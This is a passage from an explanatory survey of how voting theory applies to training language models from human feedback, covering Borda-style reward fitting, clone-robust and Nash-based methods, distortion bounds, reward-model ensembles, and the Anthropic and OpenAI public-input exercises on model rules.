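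The starting model also affects which answer is more common after training. In the first example with 23 voters, C's higher score nearly doubles its odds against B. If the starting model was three times as likely to write B as C, B is still more common after training. Halpern and colleagues therefore state the link to Borda in terms of how much training raises an answer's probability, not how probable the answer ends up. Elections have no close equivalent to these starting odds, which depend on how often similar text appeared on the internet.

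### What Arrow's theorem says about RLHF

Mishra argues from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through a democratic process. The paper's example shows only that two voting rules can produce different winners from the same rankings, as happened with the 23 voters.

Arrow's theorem is a different claim, and it allows many rules that treat everyone equally, including the Borda count and, under the ideal conditions, ordinary reward training. Giving up independence has a drawback, as the paraphrase of C showed, but it does not make democratic training impossible.

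Arrow also requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, so his theorem doesn't estimate how often a real group would have a problem combining its rankings. The 289 people in the kidney survey produced no majority cycle. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that public input is unworkable, and recommend asking which conditions matter for the decision at hand. A developer might well accept the loss of independence in deciding how a model should explain a maths problem, but think harder about it in deciding how the model should discuss a conspiracy theory.

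Arrow's framework also misses a difficulty specific to reward models. It lets a rule return any ranking, and every standard voting rule then respects unanimity, the one condition that hardly anyone would give up. A reward model can return only the rankings that its parameters allow, so training can violate unanimity.

Mishra's second argument uses a theorem by Amartya Sen about private matters. Sen thought that a person who wants pink walls should have them even if most people would prefer white. He proved that no rule can guarantee even two people this kind of control over one matter each, for all possible preferences, while also respecting unanimity. In Mishra's illustration, one annotator ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. If the first may decide between 1 and 3 and the second between 2 and 3, these rankings cause no conflict. Both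 annotators prefer 3 to 1, and the second prefers 2 to 3, so statement 2 wins. With these rights, the paradox arises only if the second annotator's ranking is 1, 2, 3. The first annotator then puts 3 above 1, the second puts 2 above 3, and both prefer 1 to 2, creating a cycle.

Even with that correction, Sen's theorem is a problem only where one choice has to serve everyone. A chatbot can avoid a word with one user and use it with another, just as two people can paint their own walls different colours. Mishra similarly recommends aligning systems with particular groups of users, and also asks developers to publish the voting rule they use. Both proposals are reasonable even without an impossibility theorem to support them.

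### Are preferences the right thing to count?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against aligning AI by aggregating preferences. It holds that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that a preference leaves most of these out. Someone may value both honesty and kindness without having any exchange rate between them, but a single reward number presupposes one. Preferences can also be malicious, and a theory that only covers how to satisfy them gives no way to decide which ones should count. If this is right, Borda and Copeland both aggregate the wrong quantity.

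They also argue that current practice confuses two kinds of judgment. An annotator who marks one reply as more harmful has judged it by a particular norm, but has not said which reply they would prefer overall. Reward training treats both judgments as preferences. This distinction describes annotators' work more accurately than the language of voting does. Similarly, people in the kidney interviews often gave reasons that their choices alone did not reveal.

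Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, just as people expect certain things of a good assistant whatever a particular client wants. Under their proposal, all the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these standards, which could differ between systems. The proposal still requires a collective choice about the standards, because people disagree about what a good assistant does. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about written constitutions for AI systems, which are made by combining people's principles and still leave someone to decide what happens when two principles conflict.

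Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this, since they ask whose judgments should determine the standards and favour agreement over adding up preferences. Seeking agreement lets people give reasons and change their minds, and they can debate a dozen principles but not 33,000 prompts. But it also gives each party something close to a veto, so there has to be a fallback for when talks fail. The usual fallbacks are a vote or the status quo, which here would normally be whatever the developer had already decided.

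Broad agreement on a principle can also hide disagreement about cases. Two people may both endorse "be helpful" and discover only when they see actual replies that they meant different things by it. A developer who starts from principles will therefore probably still need judgments about particular answers, and a way to combine them when they conflict. The American kidney exchange divided the work in the same way, with a committee setting the priorities and software applying them to particular patients.

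## Training methods designed with social choice theory

A developer who combines judgments about particular answers can choose the aggregation rule deliberately instead of defaulting to the Borda count implied by the loss function. RLCHF was an early proposal for this. Several later methods have more theoretical support because each starts from a known fault in reward training and includes a proof about it. There is much less evidence from actual language models.

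### Counting near-duplicates once

Suppose 52 of 100 people prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately. If everyone votes for one option and the majority splits evenly between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 votes to 26 for each floor. Voting theorists call near-identical options clones, and a voting rule is independent of clones if adding one can't change the outcome in this way.

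The Borda count gets that ballot right, since each floor still beats the Indian restaurant by 52 to 48, but it can choose the wrong winner when a slightly worse copy of an option is added. Suppose the ballot lists the Indian restaurant's main room and its draughty back room separately, and everyone likes the back room slightly less. The main room gets 48 votes against the Chinese restaurant and 100 against the back room, for a total of 148. The Chinese restaurant gets 52 against each room, for a total of 104, so the main room wins even though a majority prefers the Chinese restaurant.

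In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapted independence of clones to reward training. Their version requires that adding a close enough copy of an answer barely changes any existing reward, and that the copy and the original get nearly the same reward. They proved that the standard Bradley–Terry fit doesn't meet this requirement but a weighted version does.

The weight w of an answer is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The weighted fit multiplies the loss on each comparison of a with b by w(a) · w(b). For example, suppose the possible answers fill a square and the data contain answers at three of its corners. The answer at the middle corner has a weight of 25 percent, and the other two have 37.5 percent each. If a near-copy of one of those two is added, the answer and its copy have a combined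 weight of 42 percent, up from 37.5 percent, so the copy adds little to that answer's influence.

The weights also fix the problem in the earlier example with 23 voters, where adding a paraphrase of C moved B into first place. If A, B and C have equal weights and the two versions of C split C's weight, each of B's wins over them counts half as much. C then leads by one point, as it did before the paraphrase was added.

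Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on descriptions of Paris, each about food, art or romance. GPT-4o-mini generated the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator.

| Share of annotators | Likes most | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

These preferences form a majority cycle. Counted in percentages of votes, the Borda totals are 110 for romance, 100 for art and 90 for food. Adding restaurants as a fourth topic, in effect a copy of food, changes the totals to 170 for art, 150 for romance and 140 for food. In the experiment, which used 1,000 comparisons in each dataset, the standard fit likewise gave romance the highest average reward without restaurants and art the highest with them. Under the weighted fit, adding restaurants hardly changed the rewards for the three original topics.

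Procaccia and colleagues designed both the duplicates and the disagreement in their experiment, so it doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice, as they acknowledge. Their theorem also requires many comparisons of every pair, but a freshly generated answer often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers first.

The weighted fit also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Procaccia and colleagues used the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. If an embedding places "take this with food" next to "never take this with food", the weighted fit will treat opposite advice as duplicates. An answer unlike all the others gets a large weight, whether it is original or gibberish. Halpern and colleagues make the general point in their survey that the developer no longer has to find duplicates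 but must specify when two answers count as close.

The proof also assumes that people choose almost at random between near-copies. If everyone reliably notices that the back room is worse, the weighted fit still ranks the Indian restaurant's main room first, even when the two rooms share one restaurant's weight.

### Maximal lotteries

When majority preferences form a cycle, any single winner would lose a majority vote against some other option. A maximal lottery instead picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no single option or other lottery beats it on average. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it.

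Among the 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. Write a, b and c for the probabilities of the three options. The lottery must not lose on average to any of them:

against A: 7c − b ≥ 0

against B: a − 3c ≥ 0

against C: 3b − 7a ≥ 0

Together these require 21c ≤ 7a ≤ 3b ≤ 21c, so all four quantities are equal. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 3:7:1, which gives 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11. B is the most likely because its only defeat is by a single vote. The Borda count elects C, which is the least likely here.

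Adding an exact copy of an option only splits the option's probability between the original and the copy. But a close copy, such as a paraphrase, can take all of the original's probability if 51 percent of people prefer it, however similar the two are.

When one option beats every other by majority vote, a maximal lottery always chooses it. The group would go to the Chinese restaurant every time, and the college chatbot would never mention grants, because 80 percent of its users would rather not read about them. A maximal lottery resolves cycles without an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't represent a minority in proportion to its size.

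### Nash learning from human feedback

A chatbot has too many possible answers to list on a ballot, so Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Remi Munos and colleagues, applies the same idea to whole language models. It replaces the reward model, which gives each answer a single score, with a preference model, which reads two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Unlike single scores, a preference model can represent a cycle.

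The language model then plays a game against versions of itself. Both players answer a prompt, and each player's payoff is the predicted share of people who prefer its answer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing how it answers. Both players incur a penalty for drifting from the starting model, much as in standard training. With one prompt, a short list of answers and no penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery. Several newer training methods use the same kind of self-play, according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues.

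### How much benefit a method can lose

Comparisons alone can't identify the answer with the highest average benefit, as the college example showed. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how large the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as

distortion = (highest possible average value) / (average value the method achieves)

for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half of the benefit it could have had.

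In their model, each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability

σ( η · (value of x − value of y) )

where η measures how sharply choices follow preferences. If people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, η is log 99, or about 4.6.

Randomness in users' choices helps here. People with weak preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones, so an answer's win rate carries some information about how strongly people feel. But σ flattens out, so a very strong preference changes the win rate less than proportionally. Suppose η is 4.6 and 10.5 percent of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, because the few users who strongly prefer A offset the many who slightly prefer something else,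 even though A's average value is 0.105 and every other answer's is 0.045.

If each user makes one comparison, the data give no hint that A is special. With a long list of answers, any method will probably miss it and deliver less than half of the possible benefit. Gölz and colleagues used populations like this one to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

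which is about η/2 when η is large. The table gives their bounds for two methods, also for large η.

| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | at least about η, at most about η²/4 | can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 |

The proof for Nash learning is short. Replacing the curve σ with straight lines gives, for values between 0 and 1,

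P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ η · ( 1/4 · value of x − ℓ · value of y )

where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2) / η. Average this over the population, with x drawn from the Nash solution and y from the best possible one. The Nash solution never loses on average, so the left side is at least zero. The best average value is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash solution's, which is the formula above. The proof for the Borda count uses the straight lines twice, so the factor is squared.

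When η is 4.6, Nash learning's distortion is at most 2.34, so it could deliver as little as 43 percent of the possible benefit. Gölz and colleagues call this quite reasonable for a worst case.

Standard RLHF can do much worse when the compared answers differ from those the model can give. Suppose 96 percent of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4 percent value only B, at 1. Both A and B usually lose to C, but B wins slightly more often (4.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 for A) because the 4 percent strongly prefer it. If annotators hardly ever compare A with B, B gets the higher reward. If the starting model also almost never writes C, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training favours B, whose average value is 0.04, over A, whose average is 0.21. Nash learning would favour A, because A wins 70 percent of comparisons with B.

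These results are mathematical proofs, not measurements of chatbots. They cover one prompt at a time and assume the model can assign any probabilities to its answers. The worst cases were also deliberately chosen to be difficult. The paper left open how well standard RLHF performs when the starting model generates the compared answers. Later work found a small average loss when the trained model generates them.

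The guarantee also gets weaker as people's choices get more reliable, and it disappears if everyone always picks the answer they value more. It depends on people wavering because they care little about which answer they pick. The repeated kidney questions give this some support, since people changed their answers most when the two patients had similar scores. But annotators who are tired or have misread the instructions waver for other reasons, and the model treats that as weak preference too.

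### A good average can hide a badly served group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash bound to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. Its algorithm keeps a separate lottery for each group. It gives each user a mixture of the lotteries for that user's groups and updates those lotteries after each comparison.

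One test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers generated one comparison per person from the ratings and looked at six groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age and coffee expertise. In the other test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six fixed answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion for whichever group did worst, measured against the best single lottery for that group.

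| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Lotteries that depend on group | 1.08 | 1.07 |

On coffee, Nash learning left the worst-off group less satisfied than picking a coffee at random did. It raised average satisfaction but lowered satisfaction for several groups. Choosing at random among the six answers about the sky did badly, partly because two of them were factually wrong.

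Brodkey and colleagues did not train a language model. They also chose some groups because those groups' preferences differed from the average, which makes a single lottery look worse. People in these tests always chose the option they had rated higher. The theorem guarantees nothing in that case, so the good results are encouraging. A deployed system would have to know which groups each user belongs to, and someone would have to decide which groups to include.

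### Two answers from the same person

A developer could also collect slightly more information by recording which comparisons came from the same annotator. Anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish two annotators with the rankings BAC and CAB from two with ABC and CBA. But suppose each annotator compares A with B and A with C, and the developer links their two answers. In the first case, each annotator chooses A once, while in the second, one chooses A both times and the other never does. A is therefore a compromise in the first case but divides people in the second, which matters to a developer who wants to avoid answers that some people hate.

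The same method identifies the hidden favourite in the example where every pair split 50–50. If a person's two choices are independent given their values, about 28 percent of people asked to compare A with two other answers choose A both times. For any other answer, the figure is about 25 percent.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes theorems that generalise this. They apply when each person's values are a weighted sum of known features and the population meets some mild conditions. Two comparisons per annotator, but not one, are then enough to work out how common each type of person is. A developer could use this information to maximise average benefit, give more weight to the worst off, or pursue some other goal. Asking people to pick the best of three answers provides similar information, according to a related result. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly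 they feel.

Collecting more than one comparison from each person does not help if the method ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues proved that, however many comparisons each person makes, their lower bound still applies to any rule that gives little probability to an option that loses every majority contest. Such rules include the Borda count and maximal lotteries.

This takes little extra work where annotators already make hundreds of comparisons each, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT. The developer mainly has to keep the labels that connect a person's answers, which raises privacy questions, and recruit enough people for the types to be meaningful. The theorems describe what a developer could learn from unlimited data if the model of people's values is right. That model may well be wrong, since half of the people in the kidney interviews used some attribute in a way that no weighted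 sum can represent. The theorems also don't show that a chatbot trained this way would be better.

### Several reward models instead of one

Every method so far produces one policy for each user or group. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of reward models and give each one a weight. They aim for pairwise calibration. If 70 percent of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70 percent of the total weight should score it higher. The method needs no information about who the annotators are.

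Four reward models would be enough to match the 23 voters exactly.

| Ranking | Voters | Weight in the ensemble, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 8 |
| ACB | 4 | 0 |
| BCA | 9 | 5 |
| CAB | 4 | 4 |
| CBA | 2 | 6 |

Both columns give the same result for every pair, so the ensemble preserves the cycle. But reward models with a combined weight of 10 out of 23 rank C first, though only six voters did. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble can match the pairwise votes even when its mix of rankings differs from the voters'.

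They proved that finding an exactly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with one prompt and perfect knowledge of the votes. Finding an approximately calibrated one is easier in principle. If a developer could build k reward models that each copied the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), as in an opinion poll. The typical error would be at most 10 percentage points with 25 reward models and about 22 with five.

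The researchers build the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns to predict the share of annotators who preferred each answer, and each later model learns to predict the remaining error. After adding each model, the researchers readjust all the models' weights in the ensemble. They tested this method with Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, on four datasets containing between 3,217 and 263,256 pairs of answers. In the largest dataset, other AI models supplied the ratings. On all four, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

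An ensemble can win that comparison easily, because the comparison treats a single reward model as putting all the weight on one side. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, the average majority in one dataset, the single model is off by 37 points. Two reward models that always contradict each other would be off by only 13, even if they had learned nothing. The result on Reddit summaries is more convincing, because the average majority there was 84 percent and contradictory models would usually do worse than a single one. The models in each ensemble also ranked new answers differently from one another. The researchers checked this by having the models score 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, but did not train a separate chatbot on each reward.

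Each extra reward model requires another round of training and adds another language model to store when the system is in use. The method also needs several annotators per pair, and even then the shares are only rough estimates. If the public is evenly divided, four annotators will split two to two only three times in eight.

A developer with such an ensemble could show users several answers, let them pick the model that suits them, or draw a model at random for each request. Random draws would preserve minority views, but also mistakes. If a fifth of annotators preferred a reply with the wrong dose of a medicine, about a fifth of users could get it. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the reward models furthest from general opinion without losing too much calibration. This removes some of these errors, but also the most unusual views the ensemble was supposed to preserve.

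## Public input into the rules for Claude and ChatGPT

All of these methods combine people's judgments of particular answers. Developers also write general rules for how a model should behave and train the model to follow them, so they could consult the public on those rules instead. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each asked about a thousand people for their views. Anthropic's experiment used an explicit voting rule to combine the answers, the kind of step that Conitzer and colleagues called for in 2024, while OpenAI left the decisions to its staff.

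### Americans propose rules for a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the company did not track. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

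According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing rules. Each participant had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding one.

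Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed proposals that new principles could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no way to do.

### The voting rule

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups. It places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, more than the number of participants the paper reports.) Each statement then gets a score called group-aware consensus, which with two groups is

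score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The researchers accepted statements that scored at least 0.723. This scoring method differs from counting everyone together, as two hypothetical statements with the same overall support show.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone agrees | Score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | yes |
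| Statement 2 | 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | no |

A statement needed at least 72 percent support in both groups, and passing on it counted against it as much as disagreeing did. This bar was much higher than a majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

The rule protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose 50 people in group B object to a statement, but everyone else in group B and 90 percent of group A agree with it. The statement scores 0.78 and is included. The groups also depend on the votes on every statement, so votes about one subject can affect whether a statement about another is included. The Borda count fails independence in a similar way.

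The researchers, not the participants, chose the cutoff. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the rules that Anthropic was using for Claude, which they call the Standard constitution, and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two lists to be similar enough for the same training method to work on both. At a cutoff of 0.70, half of the 275 statements would have qualified.

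### From statements to a trained model

Staff then merged similar statements by hand to avoid the problem of clones, where an idea gains weight just because several people submitted it. The Standard constitution had not gone through this step, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times. Staff also reworded each statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

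The wording matters because in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model compares pairs of replies according to the principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model. This adds a second round of aggregation, with the principles acting as voters. The public list asks for clear and concise answers and also for information that reflects all sides, but a reply that covers every side of a dispute is seldom the most concise one. The voting rule determined what went on the list but not how to resolve such conflicts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left these trade-offs to the model, and that they weighted all the principles equally although people probably care more about some than others.

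The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. On a test of social bias, the Public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. When raters compared the models for harm, the scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means they would choose one model over the other about 53 percent of the time. The paper labels this measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

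Another test compared how the models and Americans from across the political spectrum answered opinion polls. The Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the Standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. A public that votes for impartiality might well want that, so a fair vote on the rules need not produce a chatbot that answers as the voters would.

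None of these tests measures how closely a model follows its constitution. The best evidence on that comes from individual replies. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Standard model refused to answer, while the Public model explained why scientists think it was real.

Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how much people agreed. On half of the statements, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by at least 75 percentage points. But the researchers accept that people who agree on principles can still disagree about particular cases. The resulting constitution also gives the least guidance where the public is most divided, because the rule drops contested statements.

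The Public model was only for research, but Anthropic said in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI asks about particular replies

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader public input. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a larger effort. Its roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

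Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by comparing replies in pairs, random guessing would have agreed 50 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure may also overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had trained the model on data about human preferences, which could partly explain the agreement.

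Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model suggested edits and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. This method is an aggregation rule, though OpenAI does not call it one. If the Spec favours a cautious reply and 60 of 100 people prefer a franker one, changing the Spec to favour the franker reply raises agreement on that pair from 40 to 60 percent, however strongly the other 40 people object.

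In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported those changes. This was slower but caught more. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

Internal reviewers made the final decisions under both methods. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that a person ranking four replies would have no reason to think about, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidance on generating political content.

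This was more like the public comment that the American kidney exchange invited on its priority points than a vote. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. Anthropic's rule likewise kept only what both opinion groups supported. Both companies found ways to use shared views, but a theory of social choice is needed because people disagree.

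### How the companies made their 2026 documents

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, together with several Claude models and "many other contributors", and thanks external reviewers. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. It expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on future versions of the document. The announcement does not mention a public survey or a vote.

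According to the same announcement, Claude uses the constitution to write training data, including rankings of possible replies. The people who wrote the constitution therefore influence many comparisons that paid annotators might once have made.

OpenAI's process is also internal, though it gives the public more of a role. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from many departments approves the final version. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, which it gets through forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs".

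The October 2026 revision organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of the announcement, reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and will keep improving it as it learns from research, use and feedback. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the company also asked the public where they disagree with the new balance.

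Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in substance to the old one but objected to the removal of a section on loving humanity, which OpenAI had classified as style guidance. OpenAI's staff made a judgment about values when they classified it that way.

The new Spec also warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The warning is about individual conversations, but it would apply equally to the simulated votes that Conitzer and colleagues suggested.

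Neither company gives a rule for counting outside views in its account of its 2026 document. Of these exercises, only the Polis experiment had a stated voting rule, which was used to choose principles for a research model. Another developer may have published such a rule for a commercial model, or Anthropic or OpenAI may use one in a part of training it has not described.

### Who should write the rules?

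One argument for company authorship is that the document has to make sense as a whole. Askell and colleagues think that training a model on even a narrow rule can change how it behaves elsewhere. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about helping. So they prefer to explain their reasons and rely mostly on the model's judgment. They don't present this as an objection to public input, but a list of 95 separately approved statements is the kind of document Anthropic has moved away from. Clear rules are also much easier to vote on than descriptions of good judgment.

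The companies also appeal to expertise. OpenAI says that no one person can keep track of all of a model's behaviour, its training and the consequences, so specialists from many departments need to review each change. It says these specialists often reach consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. The company would also have to answer for the harm if a popular change went wrong. These are good reasons to give specialists a large role, but weaker reasons to give the final say only to specialists who work for the company, which earns money from the model.

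The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls public input crucial because AI will shape how people work and communicate. Huang and colleagues add an argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel that people who disagree about the right principles may still accept the result of a fair process. How fair the Polis process was depends partly on how staff chose the first statements, the cutoff and the final wording. They published the data and described these choices, so outsiders can at least check them.

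Collective input may also catch things that a small group of authors would miss. The Standard constitution discouraged discrimination but said little about accessibility, and members of the public filled that gap, though they would not necessarily fill others. Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, criticises Anthropic's new constitution for not naming human rights explicitly, an omission that could matter when governments use AI for surveillance or in war. The Standard constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public's list appears to borrow from almost no existing document. A panel of lawyers would probably help more with human rights than another thousand survey participants.

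OpenAI mainly handles disagreement by letting users change the defaults. That works for many contested subjects, but it cannot work for the firm limits that no user may override. OpenAI says that public input is also least likely to change these limits. Its caution is understandable, since many of them exist to prevent catastrophic harm, but it leaves the public with the least influence over the rules that individuals cannot change for themselves.
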